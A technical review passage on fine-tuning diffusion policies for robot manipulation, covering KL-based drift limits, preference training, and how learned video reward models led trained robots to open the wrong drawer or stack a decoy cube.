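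The lower drift measurement is accurate because the two policies overlap more when there is more noise. But many researchers add noise only during training and then run the robot without it. The shift between the policies remains, and the measurement taken with noise understates it.

The total also doesn't show where the shift occurred. If the shift is spread evenly over 100 chunks, ten denoising steps and 56 numbers per chunk, each number moves by about 0.0005. If it all falls on one number at one step, that number moves by 0.11. In a workspace 60 cm wide, with commands from 0 to 1, this is 6.6 cm, provided the later steps don't undo it.

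### Forward and reverse KL

KL divergence depends on which policy's actions it averages over. The version above, reverse KL, averages over the fine-tuned policy's actions, so it is large when that policy often does something the base policy almost never does. Forward KL averages over the base policy's actions, so it is large when the fine-tuned policy has nearly stopped doing something the base policy does often.

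Suppose the drawer robot's base policy grips the left end of the handle half the time and the right end the other half, except that once in 100,000 attempts it wedges a finger into the gap. The table compares two ways this policy might change.

| After fine-tuning | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| Left end 99%, right end 1%, wedging as rare as before | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| Left end 45%, right end 45%, wedging 10% | 0.83 | 0.11 |

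The wedging barely raises forward KL, because the base policy hardly ever does it. Reverse KL penalizes the wedging more than the near-loss of one grip. So in principle, reverse KL is better for preventing out-of-distribution actions, and forward KL is better for preventing a loss of variety.

Forward KL is easier to use, however. It equals a constant minus the average log-probability that the fine-tuned policy assigns to the base policy's actions. If recorded actions are used in place of the base policy's, lowering forward KL is behavior cloning, which can be done with the ordinary denoising loss. So any method that keeps imitating demonstrations during fine-tuning is applying something close to a forward KL penalty. But this penalty measures drift only in situations that appear in the recordings.

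### A reverse KL penalty toward the base policy

Chen, Jha and colleagues (2025), in *FDPP*, use a reverse KL penalty where the reward leaves out the task itself. One of their simulated tasks is to push a T-shaped block to a target. A person compared 1,024 pairs of situations, preferring those in which the pusher stayed out of a forbidden area at the bottom right. A reward model learned from these choices, so the reward covers where the pusher is but ignores where the block ends up. PPO then fine-tuned the denoising steps to maximize

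reward − α · Σₖ KLₖ

where KLₖ is the divergence from the base policy at step k. (The published formula has a plus sign, which would reward drift, but the reported effects are those of a penalty.) The sampler uses 50 steps with noise, so every KLₖ is finite.

When Chen and colleagues varied α on the pushing task, a large value kept the policy almost unchanged, while a small value let it follow the preference but sharply reduced its success rate. This happened because nothing else in the objective preserved the skill of pushing the block. They looked for a value in between, and the resulting policy learned to go around the forbidden area, but success fell from 98% to 90% and the average attempt grew from 58 steps to 120.

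The penalty preserved the robot's skill here, but it also pulled the pusher back toward the forbidden area, because the base policy goes there. If people's requirements differ from what they demonstrated, holding a robot closer to the base policy can make it less safe.

The conflict was smaller in two block-stacking tasks, where the preferences suited the original goal. A preference for centered blocks reduced the final offset from 3.9 cm to 0.9 cm and raised success from 88% to 92%. A preference for aligned edges reduced the final misalignment from 33 to 21 degrees and raised success to 96%. On these tasks α had a less regular effect, and Chen and colleagues leave automatic tuning to future work.

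### Forward KL in preference training

Preferences can also train a policy without a reward model. In direct preference optimization, the policy learns to make the preferred recording in each pair more probable relative to the rejected one. A 2025 paper by Shan, Fan and colleagues, in *Forward KL Regularized Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Policies*, applies this to diffusion policies. Like RoboFFT, their method substitutes the denoising error for the probability, so a lower error stands for a more likely action. Their loss is essentially

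−log sigmoid( −ρ · (e⁺ − e⁻) ) + λ · e_data

where e⁺ and e⁻ are the errors on the preferred and rejected recordings, e_data is the average error on the original dataset, and ρ sets how sharply the loss responds to the difference. The last term is the forward KL penalty, and λ is its strength. It ties the policy directly to the recorded data. The recordings came from software, though. In the manipulation tasks, an imperfect policy made 2,500 attempts per task and a script chose the preferred recordings.

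Shan and colleagues compared this penalty with no penalty and with an existing loss based on reverse KL. The table shows how much preference training changed each policy's success rate, as a percentage of its starting value. For the three locomotion tasks, it shows the change in return instead, also as a percentage of the starting value.

| Simulated task | Forward KL | Reverse KL loss | No penalty |
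|---|---|---|---|
| Door Open | +40 | +22 | −42 |
| Drawer Open | +47 | +7 | −74 |
| Button Press | +59 | +61 | −100 |
| Walker2D | +75 | −89 | −95 |
| Hopper | +65 | −34 | −98 |
| HalfCheetah | +15 | −45 | −101 |

Without a penalty, preference training ruined the policies. The loss depends only on the difference between two errors, so a policy can lower it by raising its error on both recordings, as long as the error on the rejected one rises more. If both errors start at 0.2, and the error rises to 0.3 on the preferred recording and 0.5 on the rejected one, the loss falls even though the policy has become less likely to generate either recording. Shan and colleagues tracked the errors on two tasks and found that both rose.

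Shan and colleagues conclude that forward KL is better at preventing out-of-distribution actions, the opposite of what one would expect from the definitions. This result comes from the particular reverse KL loss they tested, which subtracts the base policy's errors on the same two recordings. Training can't change those errors, so nothing in the loss stops both of the new policy's errors from rising, as they point out. The comparison is good evidence for continued training on the data, but weak evidence about a reverse KL penalty computed on the fine-tuned policy's own denoising steps, as in FDPP and BDPO.

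They treat λ as a setting to tune. Their final loss moves the penalty inside the sigmoid, which puts it on the same scale as the preference term and makes a good value of λ easier to find.

### Alternating imitation and reward

Gao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *IN-RIL*, keep the two objectives in separate updates. After one step of behavior cloning on the demonstrations, the policy takes m steps of reinforcement learning, and then the cycle repeats:

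θ ← θ − α_IL · ∇L_IL   (once)
θ ← θ − α_RL · ∇L_RL   (m times)

θ stands for the network's weights, L_IL and L_RL are the imitation and reinforcement learning losses, and the two α's are learning rates. A larger m means a weaker tie to the demonstrations.

Imitation and reward updates can undo each other, and Gao and colleagues found that simply alternating between them could severely harm performance. Their first remedy adjusts the gradients so that a small update shouldn't make either objective worse. Their second uses separate networks, training a base policy by imitation and a residual policy by reward. Imitation training doesn't constrain the residual policy, so the correction it learns can still move the executed action away from the demonstrations.

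Drift was measured by the imitation loss on the demonstrations, in tests of seven values of m on three tasks. Under reinforcement learning alone, the loss rose sharply. With alternating updates, it stayed under control and often fell again after an initial rise. On Hopper, the simulated hopping robot, performance under reinforcement learning alone began to decline after about 4 million steps, while several values of m prevented the decline.

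The benefit depended on the algorithm. On the two-armed Transport task, IDQL's success rose from 12% to 88%, while DPPO's rose only from 89% to 95%. Adding a constant behavior-cloning loss to DPPO, similar to the one that rescued the Gaussian policy in the furniture test, lowered its success on Transport to 41%. Gao and colleagues argue that such losses are hard to balance against the reward, so a different weight might have done better.

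On furniture assembly, alternating between reward and imitation updates raised a residual policy's success rate from 63% to 98% on the lamp and from 73% to 93% on the round table. But Ankile and colleagues had already reached 97% and 94% on these tasks with a residual policy trained on reward alone. The imitation updates may therefore have made learning faster or more reliable without raising the best achievable success rate.

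Gao and colleagues also tried to derive the best m from theory. They maximize reward progress per update, which in the usual case gives no finite m because more reward updates always look better. They keep some imitation for practical reasons and propose a formula in which m grows when the reward and imitation gradients conflict. The formula therefore weakens imitation when reward conflicts most with the demonstrations, whereas a safety rule would probably need to strengthen it. In their experiments, they use a constant m. They recommend 5 to 15 in the main text and 3 to 5 in the appendix.

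### Real demonstrations during simulated training

A policy that practices in simulation can also drift toward behavior that works only there. To prevent this, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Sim-Real Co-Training for VLA Models*, continue to train on demonstrations from the physical robot. They first fine-tune a vision-language-action model on a mixture of real and simulated demonstrations. The model then practices in simulation with the loss

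L = L_RL + β · L_real

where L_real is the behavior-cloning loss on 20 to 50 real demonstrations per task. The tie is to the demonstrations themselves, and specifically to the ones from the setting where the robot will work.

π₀.₅, the flow-based model tested, averaged 27% success on four physical tasks after training on real demonstrations alone, 46% after imitating real and simulated demonstrations, and 66% after the full method. Adding reinforcement learning helped most with opening a drawer, where success rose from 10% to 65%. Each figure for that task comes from 20 trials of a single trained policy.

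Another test suggests that the gain came from practice and not just from better simulated data. Shi and colleagues trained a new policy to imitate the real demonstrations together with attempts collected from a policy already trained by reinforcement learning. The new policy opened the drawer in 20% of trials.

On a pick-and-place task, leaving the real demonstrations out of the reinforcement learning stage substantially lowered real-world success. Leaving them out of both training stages reduced it to 6%, compared with 81% for the full method. The vision and language part of the model was frozen during reinforcement learning, but this was not enough to keep the policy usable on the real robot without the demonstrations.

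Holding the policy near the demonstrations helped less with following instructions. When the robot had to push the cube of a named color, its success rate reached only 18%. That rate doesn't distinguish pushing the wrong cube from failing to make proper contact, since both counted as failures.

For π₀.₅, Shi and colleagues set β to 1.0 for picking and placing and for opening the drawer, 0.2 for pushing cubes and 0.1 for closing the drawer. They tried several values on the first two tasks, and each improved on imitation alone. This suggests that β doesn't need to be set very precisely if success is the goal, but the experiments don't show how much the robot's movements changed at each setting.

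### Lifting the penalty where a correction helps

The methods so far apply their tie whether or not a change is useful. DICE-RL, the method Sun and Song propose, turns the penalty off for some actions. It trains a residual policy that corrects whole chunks:

a = π_base(o, z) + s(o, z)

Here z is the random starting noise. The correction network, s, receives the same z and can learn a different correction for each proposal. A critic, Q, estimates the value of the corrected chunk, and the network minimizes

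−Q(o, a) + β · ‖s(o, z)‖²

The penalty is the squared distance between the fine-tuned policy's action and the action the base policy would have produced from the same noise. A KL penalty over the denoising steps wouldn't work here because the base policy samples deterministically.

If the reward for success is 1 and β is 100, the penalty for a correction of length 0.1 cancels the entire reward. For a chunk of 56 numbers on a scale from −1 to 1, a correction of that length changes each number by only 0.013 on average.

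To leave room for useful corrections, DICE-RL removes the penalty for a correction that meets two conditions:

Q(o, corrected chunk) ≥ Q(o, base chunk)
Q(o, corrected chunk) − G(o) ≤ ε

G(o) is an estimate of the return from that state, based on recorded attempts, and ε is a negative number. The first condition requires the critic to predict that the correction is at least as good as the base action. The second protects against a critic that overestimates returns, by requiring its estimate to be well below the return the robot has obtained from that state.

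On Square, ε is −0.25. Suppose the robot reached some state during a successful attempt and the discounted return from there was 0.9. The critic's estimate is 0.5 for the base chunk and 0.6 for the corrected chunk. The corrected chunk has the higher estimate, and that estimate is more than 0.25 below the observed return, so the penalty is lifted. If the estimate for the corrected chunk were 0.8, the gap would be only 0.1 and the penalty would stay. The penalty would also stay if the attempt had failed, because the observed return would be 0 and the critic's estimate would have to be below −0.25 to lift it.

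The filter thus lifts the penalty mainly where the robot has already succeeded but the critic's estimate of success is still modest. The penalty comes back as the critic's estimates approach the observed returns. On Tool Hang, where ε is −0.75, the penalty is lifted only if the critic's estimate is no higher than 0.25, even when the observed return is the maximum of 1.

This test is stricter than using the critic's estimate alone, but it can still miss errors. The observed return is associated with the state, and the robot may have earned it with a different action from the one being considered. Ranking the corrected chunk above the base chunk still depends entirely on the critic. If the reward marks a wrong outcome as a success, the observed return will contain the same error.

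DICE-RL also includes measures against overestimation and instability during training. For each state, it averages over 16 draws of the starting noise, both when computing the critic's target and when updating the correction. It uses ten critics in simulation and mixes the original demonstrations into the training data, where their share starts between 50% and 90% and falls to 10%. As in BDPO's evaluations, the robot executes the highest-rated of several chunks, and the penalty doesn't apply to this choice.

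### Simulation results and what the filter contributes

Sun and Song tested DICE-RL on four Robomimic tasks, with base policies trained on 20 demonstrations for Can and 50 for the others. DICE-RL had the highest final success on every task, whether the input was exact states or camera images. DSRL mostly kept its initial performance but learned more slowly. Two other methods that learn corrections, EXPO and ResFit, were competitive on Can and Square but collapsed on the longer Transport and Tool Hang tasks. Neither explicitly penalizes departures from the base policy, and Sun and Song suggest that unrestrained exploration may have caused the collapse. The methods also differ in other ways, including how their critics handle action chunks.

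Their tests of individual components are more direct. Removing the filter, so that the penalty always applied, slowed learning and lowered final success on most tasks, with the biggest losses on Transport and Tool Hang. A uniform penalty therefore held back useful changes on these tasks.

Sun and Song also compared β values of 50, 100 and 150. On Can and Square, 50 worked best and higher values reduced success. On Transport, the three were about equal, and on Tool Hang, 100 was best. Sun and Song think the easier tasks need larger corrections, which a strong penalty suppresses, while precise insertion needs only small corrections, which incur little penalty at any of these values.

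The results of fine-tuning also depend on the base policy. Sun and Song measured how often the base policy already proposes good actions and how varied its bad ones are. On the Transport task, a base policy trained on demonstrations by operators of mixed skill initially succeeded more often than one trained on demonstrations by proficient operators, but performed worse after fine-tuning. Its failures were more varied, so a small correction network had more separate problems to fix. Policies trained on the demonstrations for a moderate time were easier to improve than those trained for longer, which proposed fewer good actions.

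### How the action distribution contracts

Sun and Song describe fine-tuning as contraction, meaning that the policy concentrates on a narrower set of successful actions. To test this, they sampled the policy's actions before and after fine-tuning, at states from the demonstrations. States where the critic's value estimate rose more also had larger drops in entropy, a measure of how varied the actions are.

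In one Tool Hang attempt, entropy fell most just before and during insertion, where success depends on precision, and changed less while the arm moved through free space. This pattern is desirable because the policy narrows less where variety does no harm.

A second analysis looked at whole trajectories. Sun and Song took pairs of nearby starting states, ran the policy from both, and tracked

c(t) = ‖sₜ − s′ₜ‖² / ‖s₀ − s′₀‖²

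where sₜ and s′ₜ are the encoded observations of the two runs after t steps. If c(t) stays small, a small difference at the start doesn't grow into a large one. The fine-tuned policy's trajectories usually stayed closer together than those of the base policy, and even closer than the human demonstrations. It also lost less success than the base policy when the researchers disturbed its actions at random, with a probability that they raised from 10% to 90%. Both results suggest that fine-tuning reduced the compounding of small errors. Sun and Song limit this claim to small disturbances along familiar paths.

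However, a contracted policy is not necessarily close to the demonstrations. Entropy measures how spread out the actions are, not where they are centered, so a policy that consistently opened the wrong drawer could also have low entropy. The entropy analysis also uses only demonstrated states and relies on the critic's own estimates of value.

### Choosing the strength

The five methods differ in what they tie the policy to, but their developers chose the strength in similar ways.

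| Source | Tied to | Strength | Basis for the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Base policy | Weight α on reverse KL | Balance between preference and task success |
| Shan and colleagues | Recorded data | Weight λ on denoising loss | Tuning |
| Gao and colleagues | Demonstrations | One imitation update per 5 to 15 reward updates | Performance and stability |
| Shi and colleagues | Real demonstrations | β from 0.1 to 1.0 for π₀.₅ | Set separately for each task |
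| Sun and Song | Base policy | β of 50 or 100 | Success on each task |

None of them derived the strength from a safety requirement, such as a maximum rate of collisions. A setting tuned for success allows as much drift as helps increase the reward, and although that setting may be safe, the tuning doesn't test for safety.

The earlier inequality shows how a KL limit could be derived from a safety requirement. Suppose the base policy tips over a cabinet in 1% of attempts, and its owner will accept at most 5% after fine-tuning. Guaranteeing this through KL alone requires keeping the divergence below 0.041 nats for the whole attempt. With 100 chunks and a σ of 0.05, that permits a shift of about 0.0014 in one number per chunk, at one denoising step. In a workspace 60 cm wide, this is less than a millimeter.

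Such a limit would rule out many of the corrections that make fine-tuning worthwhile, because it must be tight enough to be safe even if all the drift goes toward tipping the cabinet. A limit on how hard the robot may pull would address the danger more directly and leave the policy free to change in other ways. The KL guarantee also requires knowing the base policy's accident rate. If that rate is 1%, 300 supervised attempts would be expected to produce only three accidents.

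## When the reward favors the wrong behavior

The reward determines the direction in which a policy moves from its base, even when limits on drift restrict the distance. If a particular mistake earns a high reward, training can make that mistake more common even as the success rate rises. Luo and colleagues found this with the drawer robot and worked out when to expect it.

### Where rewards come from

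A simulator can compute a sparse success reward from the positions of the objects, but on a physical robot a person usually has to watch and judge every attempt.

Hand-written rewards can add partial credit, so the robot also learns from attempts that don't complete the task. On a pick-and-place task, Shi and colleagues gave π₀.₅ a reward of 0.2 for grasping the object and 1 for placing it. For another model, they based the reward on the distances from the gripper to the object and from the object to its container.

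A robot rewarded for partial progress can sometimes earn that reward in unintended ways. *Push Smarter, Not Harder* (2025) describes a robot that pushed boxes toward a receptacle and earned reward for their combined progress. It often gathered the boxes in a corner to push several at once, sometimes pushing them away from the receptacle to do so. A revised reward reduced the extra credit for group pushes. In this system, reinforcement learning trained a high-level policy, not the diffusion policy below it, but a fine-tuned diffusion policy could exploit such a reward in the same way.

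Learned visual reward models score an attempt from camera images and a written instruction, so they don't need a person to judge each attempt or a formula for each task. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) built one, *Robometer*, from a vision-language model with four billion parameters. For each frame of a video, Robometer estimates how far the task has progressed and the probability that the robot has succeeded.

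Robometer learned from more than a million recordings of people and 21 types of robot, many of them failed attempts. For a successful demonstration, the training target for progress rises evenly from 0 to 1. Failed attempts have no obvious target, so the model also learns to pick the better of two videos. Some pairs show a good and a bad attempt at the same task, and others pair a video with a partly rewound copy, in which the robot seems to undo its work. Liang and colleagues also paired videos of different tasks and set the progress target to zero for the one that didn't match the instruction.

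Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, trained models to score a whole attempt from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect completion). Most of their recordings were successful demonstrations, so they created failures by changing the instruction. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot counts as a failure if the instruction is to clean the pot. They also cut successful videos short. On a benchmark of 2,831 attempts whose scores people had checked, the larger RoboReward model was the most accurate of 22 models, with an average error of 0.67 points.

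Reward models like these can produce large improvements. Lee and colleagues used noise steering to fine-tune a diffusion policy on a physical arm and tested each policy in 20 trials. Success at opening a drawer rose from 10% to 80% with RoboReward's scores, compared with 90% when a person judged the attempts. Success at moving a toy monkey rose from 5% to 50% with RoboReward and 75% with a person. With Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model that was less accurate on the benchmark, success reached only 45% on the drawer and 10% on the toy. In simulation, Lee and colleagues found a correlation of 0.83 between a reward model's accuracy on recorded attempts and the performance of the policy it trained. They concluded that accuracy on recordings is an effective guide to how useful a reward model will be.

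A reward model that is accurate on recordings can still be unreliable during training. Liang and colleagues had a robot practice moving a bowl from a dish rack to a cluttered table, using noise steering on π₀. When they used a RoboReward model to evaluate the attempts, 45 of its 51 reports of success were wrong, often because the robot had handled some other object. The robot's success rate still rose from 20% to 55%. With Robometer, it rose to 85%, and all 18 reported successes were real.

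In a longer task, the robot had to put a corn cob in a pot before adding the lid. RoboReward often gave the maximum score when the corn landed near the pot, and the trained policy often dropped it elsewhere in the dish rack. Success stayed at 20%, compared with 70% after training with Robometer.

### Two drawers

Robometer made no such mistakes with the bowl, but Luo and colleagues found that it makes them with drawers. They classified every attempt using the simulator's record of the drawers' final positions, which the reward model never received. In a wrong-object failure, the robot performs the requested action on an object the instruction did not name. In this task, this meant failing to open the middle drawer far enough and pulling the upper drawer out more than 20 mm further. The remaining unsuccessful attempts counted as other failures, and in most of them the robot achieved little.

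The base policy had learned from demonstrations alone. Luo and colleagues fine-tuned its whole denoising network with PPO, treating each of five denoising steps as a decision, as DPPO does. Each training run had 40 rounds of 126 attempts, 5,040 in total. The reward for each attempt was the probability that the robot had opened the middle drawer, as estimated by Robometer after the last of eight video frames.

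For comparison, they repeated the training with a reward based on true task completion. This reward was the middle drawer's final opening divided by the 54 mm required for success, capped at 1. Everything else stayed the same, so any consistent difference in behavior must come from the reward. They also trained policies on RoboReward's scores and on the reward recipe that Robometer's developers published for practice on real robots. The table shows how outcome rates changed, in percentage points, from the base policy's 17.2% success and 14.1% wrong-object failures.

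| Reward | Training runs | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 5 | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| Robometer's published recipe | 3 | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| RoboReward | 3 | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| True task completion | 5 | +13.9 | +1.6 |

RoboReward and the published recipe increased both outcomes, as Robometer did. Wrong-object failures rose by 9.2 to 13.5 points in the five Robometer runs and changed by −0.4 to +4.1 points in the five completion runs. Luo and colleagues then added three more runs for each of these two rewards. Across all eight runs per reward, wrong-object failures were 8.3 points higher with Robometer than with completion, a difference that chance would produce about twice in 10,000 repetitions.

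Another problem with the published recipe is that it ends an attempt as soon as Robometer's estimated probability of success exceeds 0.6. On a separate set of drawer attempts, 89% of the wrong-object failures would have crossed this threshold, compared with only 73% of the successes.

Luo and colleagues also tested a second base policy, which had already had some training with learned rewards, on a different drawer layout. Robometer training raised its success by 8.4 points and its wrong-object failures by 3.8, while a completion reward raised success by 13.3 points and didn't increase wrong-object failures. When they compared attempts from the same starting conditions before and after Robometer training, 302 attempts across five runs had changed from other failures to successes, 189 from other failures to wrong-object failures, and only 45 from successes to wrong-object failures. The robot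 had become better at opening drawers, but not at choosing the right one.

The problem carried over to a physical robot. Luo and colleagues recreated the simulated scene with a real cabinet and a Franka arm, then tested the policies without further training. They ran 120 trials for the base policy and 120 for each group of trained policies, in randomized order.

| Policy | Success | Wrong-object failures |
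|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained on true task completion | 20.0% | 10.0% |

The Robometer policies' rate of wrong-object failures was 14.2 percentage points higher than the completion policies', with a 95% confidence interval of about 4 to 25 points. Each group had three separately trained policies, each tested in 40 trials. The Robometer policies pulled the wrong drawer in 9, 11 and 9 trials, and none of the completion policies did so in more than 5. This is good evidence that the problem isn't limited to the simulator, though its size on real hardware remains uncertain. The trials tell us less about success, because the Robometer policies' improvement over the base policy could be chance.

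### Why the reward model looked accurate

A common way to test a reward model is to calculate how often it scores a randomly chosen success higher than a randomly chosen failure. Random guessing would do so half the time. On the base policy's attempts, Robometer scored the success higher 85% of the time overall, but only 53.9% of the time when the failure was a wrong-object failure, compared with 91.4% for all other failures.

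The overall figure is an average of these two rates, weighted by how common each type of failure is. Of the base policy's 424 failures, 72 were wrong-object failures, a share of 17%. This gives

0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.914 = 0.85

Robometer therefore looks accurate because most failures are easy to recognize. On attempts from the second base policy and the policies trained from it, its overall accuracy was 81%, but it ranked a success above a wrong-object failure only 37% of the time. Someone choosing between reward models by overall accuracy would miss this weakness.

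Luo and colleagues then changed only the instruction for the same videos. When the instruction named the top drawer, attempts that had opened the middle drawer scored 0.75 on average, and attempts that had opened the top drawer scored 0.60. When the instruction was to pick up a cup, both scores fell below 0.02. Robometer's score depends on the type of task but hardly on which drawer the instruction names. RoboReward also scored the middle drawer slightly higher when the instruction named the top one. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) reports a related weakness, in which visual reward models give contradictory scores to the same attempt when the instruction is paraphrased.

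This failure occurred even though Robometer's training included mismatched instructions. When choosing between videos of different tasks, it picks the one that matches the instruction 97.6% of the time. But two different tasks usually differ in many visible ways, so a model can tell them apart without learning which of several similar objects an instruction refers to. Luo and colleagues recommend training reward models on videos of the same action performed on another object in the same scene.

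### How a KL penalty reweights outcomes

Wrong-object failures became more common, even though Robometer scored successes slightly higher than them, because they also replaced other failures, which scored much lower. A simplified version of training makes this precise.

Suppose training maximizes the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the base policy, measured over whole attempts. Let π(τ) be the trained policy's probability of producing attempt τ, π₀(τ) the base policy's probability, and r(τ) the reward. The objective is the average of

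r(τ) − β · ln( π(τ) / π₀(τ) )

over the trained policy's attempts. Now define another distribution, π\*, by multiplying each attempt's original probability by an exponential of its reward:

π\*(τ) = π₀(τ) · exp( r(τ) / β ) / Z

Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this equation for the reward gives

r(τ) = β · ln( π\*(τ) / π₀(τ) ) + β · ln Z

Substituting that into the objective cancels π₀ and leaves

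β · ln Z − β · KL(π, π\*)

The trained policy can't change Z. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only if π equals π\*, so π\* is the best possible policy under this penalty. The penalty therefore allows training to reweight the base policy's attempts by the exponential of their rewards.

The same calculation works for groups of attempts. Robometer's average score on the base policy's attempts was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-object failures and about 0.18 for other failures. Suppose every attempt has exactly its group's average score, and β is 0.5.

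| Outcome | Share before | Reward r | exp(r/β) | Share × exp(r/β) | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17.2% | 0.64 | 3.60 | 0.619 | 29.7% |
| Wrong-object failure | 14.1% | 0.61 | 3.39 | 0.478 | 23.0% |
| Other failure | 68.7% | 0.18 | 1.43 | 0.985 | 47.3% |

The fifth column adds up to 2.08, and dividing each entry by that total gives the final shares. The shares of successes and wrong-object failures both rise, while the share of other failures falls. The reward is 0.03 higher for success than for the wrong drawer, which raises the ratio of successes to wrong-object failures by only 6%.

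When the penalty is strong (large β), exp(r/β) is approximately 1 + r/β, so an outcome becomes more common if its average reward is higher than the average over all attempts. In this example, the overall average is 0.32, and wrong-object failures score almost twice that.

Weakening the penalty doesn't quickly solve the problem. At a β of 0.1, 61% of attempts succeed, 37% are wrong-object failures and 2% are other failures. Wrong-object failures only start to decline once the policy's average reward exceeds 0.61, when few other failures remain to be replaced.

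The outcome also depends on how good the base policy is. If it succeeded in 90% of attempts and the two types of failure made up 5% each, the same scores would average 0.616. This is slightly above the score for wrong-object failures, so training would make those failures slightly rarer. A reward model that is harmless for a strong base policy can therefore harm a weak one, which needs fine-tuning more.

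In their main experiments, Luo and colleagues limited the size of each update but didn't penalize distance from the base policy, so the formula is only an approximation. To test it, they reweighted the base policy's attempts, choosing β to match the increase in reward from training. This predicted a rise of 9.7 points in success and 7.2 in wrong-object failures. The measured increases over the eight Robometer runs were 10.0 and 10.2, so the formula correctly predicted that both would rise but underestimated the wrong-object failures. Luo and colleagues point out that reweighting can only change how often existing behaviors occur, while fine-tuning the network can also create new ones.

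### Predicting failures in a stacking task

Predicting results in advance is a better test of an explanation. Luo and colleagues therefore had a robot place a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a second cube beside it as a decoy. Half of the demonstrations showed the decoy being stacked, and the base policy mostly chose a cube by its position. If the policy learned to favor one position, it would stack whichever cube was there, so stacking the decoy competed directly with stacking the red cube.

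Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made with a cube from one position than from the other, whichever cube the robot used. When the decoy was almost the same red as the correct cube, position affected the score more than the choice of cube did. Luo and colleagues predicted that training would increase wrong-object stacks if the decoy was in the higher-scoring position, but not if the cubes swapped places.

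The predictions were right. With the decoy in the favored position, Robometer training raised wrong-object stacks from 20% to 69%, while training on true success eliminated them. When the cubes swapped places, Robometer training also cut wrong-object stacks from 18% to zero.

In a third arrangement, the decoy was again in the favored position, but it was blue in half of the training attempts. Robometer scored the red cube clearly higher than the blue one. The policy chose positions in much the same way with either decoy, so Luo and colleagues expected the higher score for red to prevail overall. Wrong-object stacks again fell from 18% to zero, even with the near-red decoy. In both arrangements without amplification, success rose above 80%.

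Swapping the positions of two cubes led to very different results, even though the reward model, task and training method were the same. Testing a reward model on one arrangement of objects is weak evidence of what it will reinforce in another.

### What the distance from the base policy misses

In the drawer experiment, the amount of drift did not reveal the problem. Luo and colleagues calculated the KL divergence from the base policy for each action chunk. It averaged 2.46 nats for policies trained on Robometer and 2.33 for those trained on true completion, and the ranges for individual runs overlapped almost completely (2.23 to 2.78 and 2.11 to 2.70). But wrong-object failures rose by 10.2 points with Robometer and 1.9 with true completion.

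A KL limit loose enough to allow the useful change would also have allowed the harmful one. An attempt contains 75 chunks, so the Robometer policies' total divergence from the base policy is about 184 nats per attempt. The base policy already pulls the wrong drawer 14.1% of the time, so a divergence of less than 2 nats would be enough, in principle, to make it do so on every attempt.

Stopping training earlier reduces the damage but also the benefit. Luo and colleagues measured both every ten rounds in the runs that started from the second base policy.

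| Rounds of training | KL per chunk (nats) | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.46 | +1.1 | +0.7 |
| 20 | 1.01 | +3.1 | +2.0 |
| 30 | 1.62 | +6.2 | +2.7 |
| 40 | 2.15 | +8.4 | +3.8 |

Wrong-object failures rose from the first checkpoint onward, so there was no safe distance at which only success had improved.

Keeping the base policy's weights fixed didn't prevent the problem either. In another experiment, Luo and colleagues froze the denoising network and trained a small selector, which started by choosing at random, to pick one of 24 noise sequences for each attempt. In one run trained on Robometer's scores, wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 of 64 attempts, and successes fell from 12 to 4. Robometer's average score still rose from 0.30 to 0.79. A selector trained on true task completion, using the same 24 sequences, succeeded in 54 attempts and pulled the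 wrong drawer in one.

This selector could not drift far as measured by KL divergence. Always choosing the same sequence diverges from choosing at random among 24 by only ln 24, or 3.2 nats for the whole attempt. Training also included a small KL penalty for moving away from random choice. But some of the sequences usually led to the wrong drawer, so choosing them more often was enough to produce the wrong behavior.

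Success fell in this run because the selector concentrated on the highest-scoring attempts, many of which were wrong-object failures. In the full fine-tuning study from the second base policy, 13 of the 16 attempts that Robometer scored highest had opened the wrong drawer. Strong optimization can therefore replace successes, as well as other failures, with wrong-object failures. Luo and colleagues tried two reward models and two training algorithms on both tasks. Wrong-object failures clearly increased in only 11 of 20 training runs, though these included all five that used Robometer on the drawer task.

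### A check before training

Because the rule uses only the base policy's attempts, researchers can apply it before spending anything on reinforcement learning. Luo and colleagues propose four steps:

1. Run the base policy from a range of starting conditions.
2. Label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every attempt with the reward model.
4. Compare the average score of the wrong-object failures with the average score of the attempts they could replace.

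If wrong-object failures score higher than the attempts they replace, training will probably make them more common. In the drawer task, they could replace any other attempt, so their scores should be compared with the overall average. In the stacking task, they mainly replaced correct stacks, so their scores should be compared with those of correct stacks. In the arrangement that went wrong, stacks of the decoy averaged 0.67, while stacks of the red cube averaged 0.55.

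The check correctly predicted whether wrong-object failures would increase in all nine studies that Luo and colleagues ran with full fine-tuning. They made seven of these predictions before training. The check took 120 to 512 attempts, whereas a single training run took 5,040. It also works on real video if a person labels the outcomes. In the base policy's trials on the Franka arm, wrong-object failures scored 0.59 on average, compared with 0.10 over all trials.

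The main limitation is that someone has to think of the wrong outcome beforehand and label it. The check on drawers would miss a policy that earns reward by slamming the cabinet unless slamming had its own label. It also can't assess a behavior that appears only during training, since the base policy's attempts contain no examples of it.

### Putting the other objects back

If a reward fails the check, the next step is to change it. One option is to train a separate classifier to recognize success. Luo and colleagues trained one on 384 attempts labeled by the simulator and used its estimates as the reward for their second base policy. Success rose by 15.8 points, and wrong-object failures did not increase. But this requires labels for each task, which general-purpose reward models are meant to avoid.

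Their other solution needs no labels. After each simulated attempt, they recreate the eight frames that the reward model will score, with every object the instruction doesn't name moved back to where it started. The robot and the named object stay where they were during the attempt. If the robot wrongly opened the upper drawer, that drawer is back in its original position in the new images, so the attempt no longer looks like progress. Robometer then scores the new images with the original instruction.

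On the drawer task, this re-rendered reward lowered the average score for wrong-object failures from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall average of 0.27, while successes still averaged 0.61. The check therefore predicted that wrong-object failures would not increase. In training, they rose by only 1.9 points and success rose by 14.1, which nearly matched the changes from rewarding true completion. In the stacking arrangement that had gone wrong, success rose from 19% to 82%, and the three trained policies never stacked the decoy in 384 attempts.

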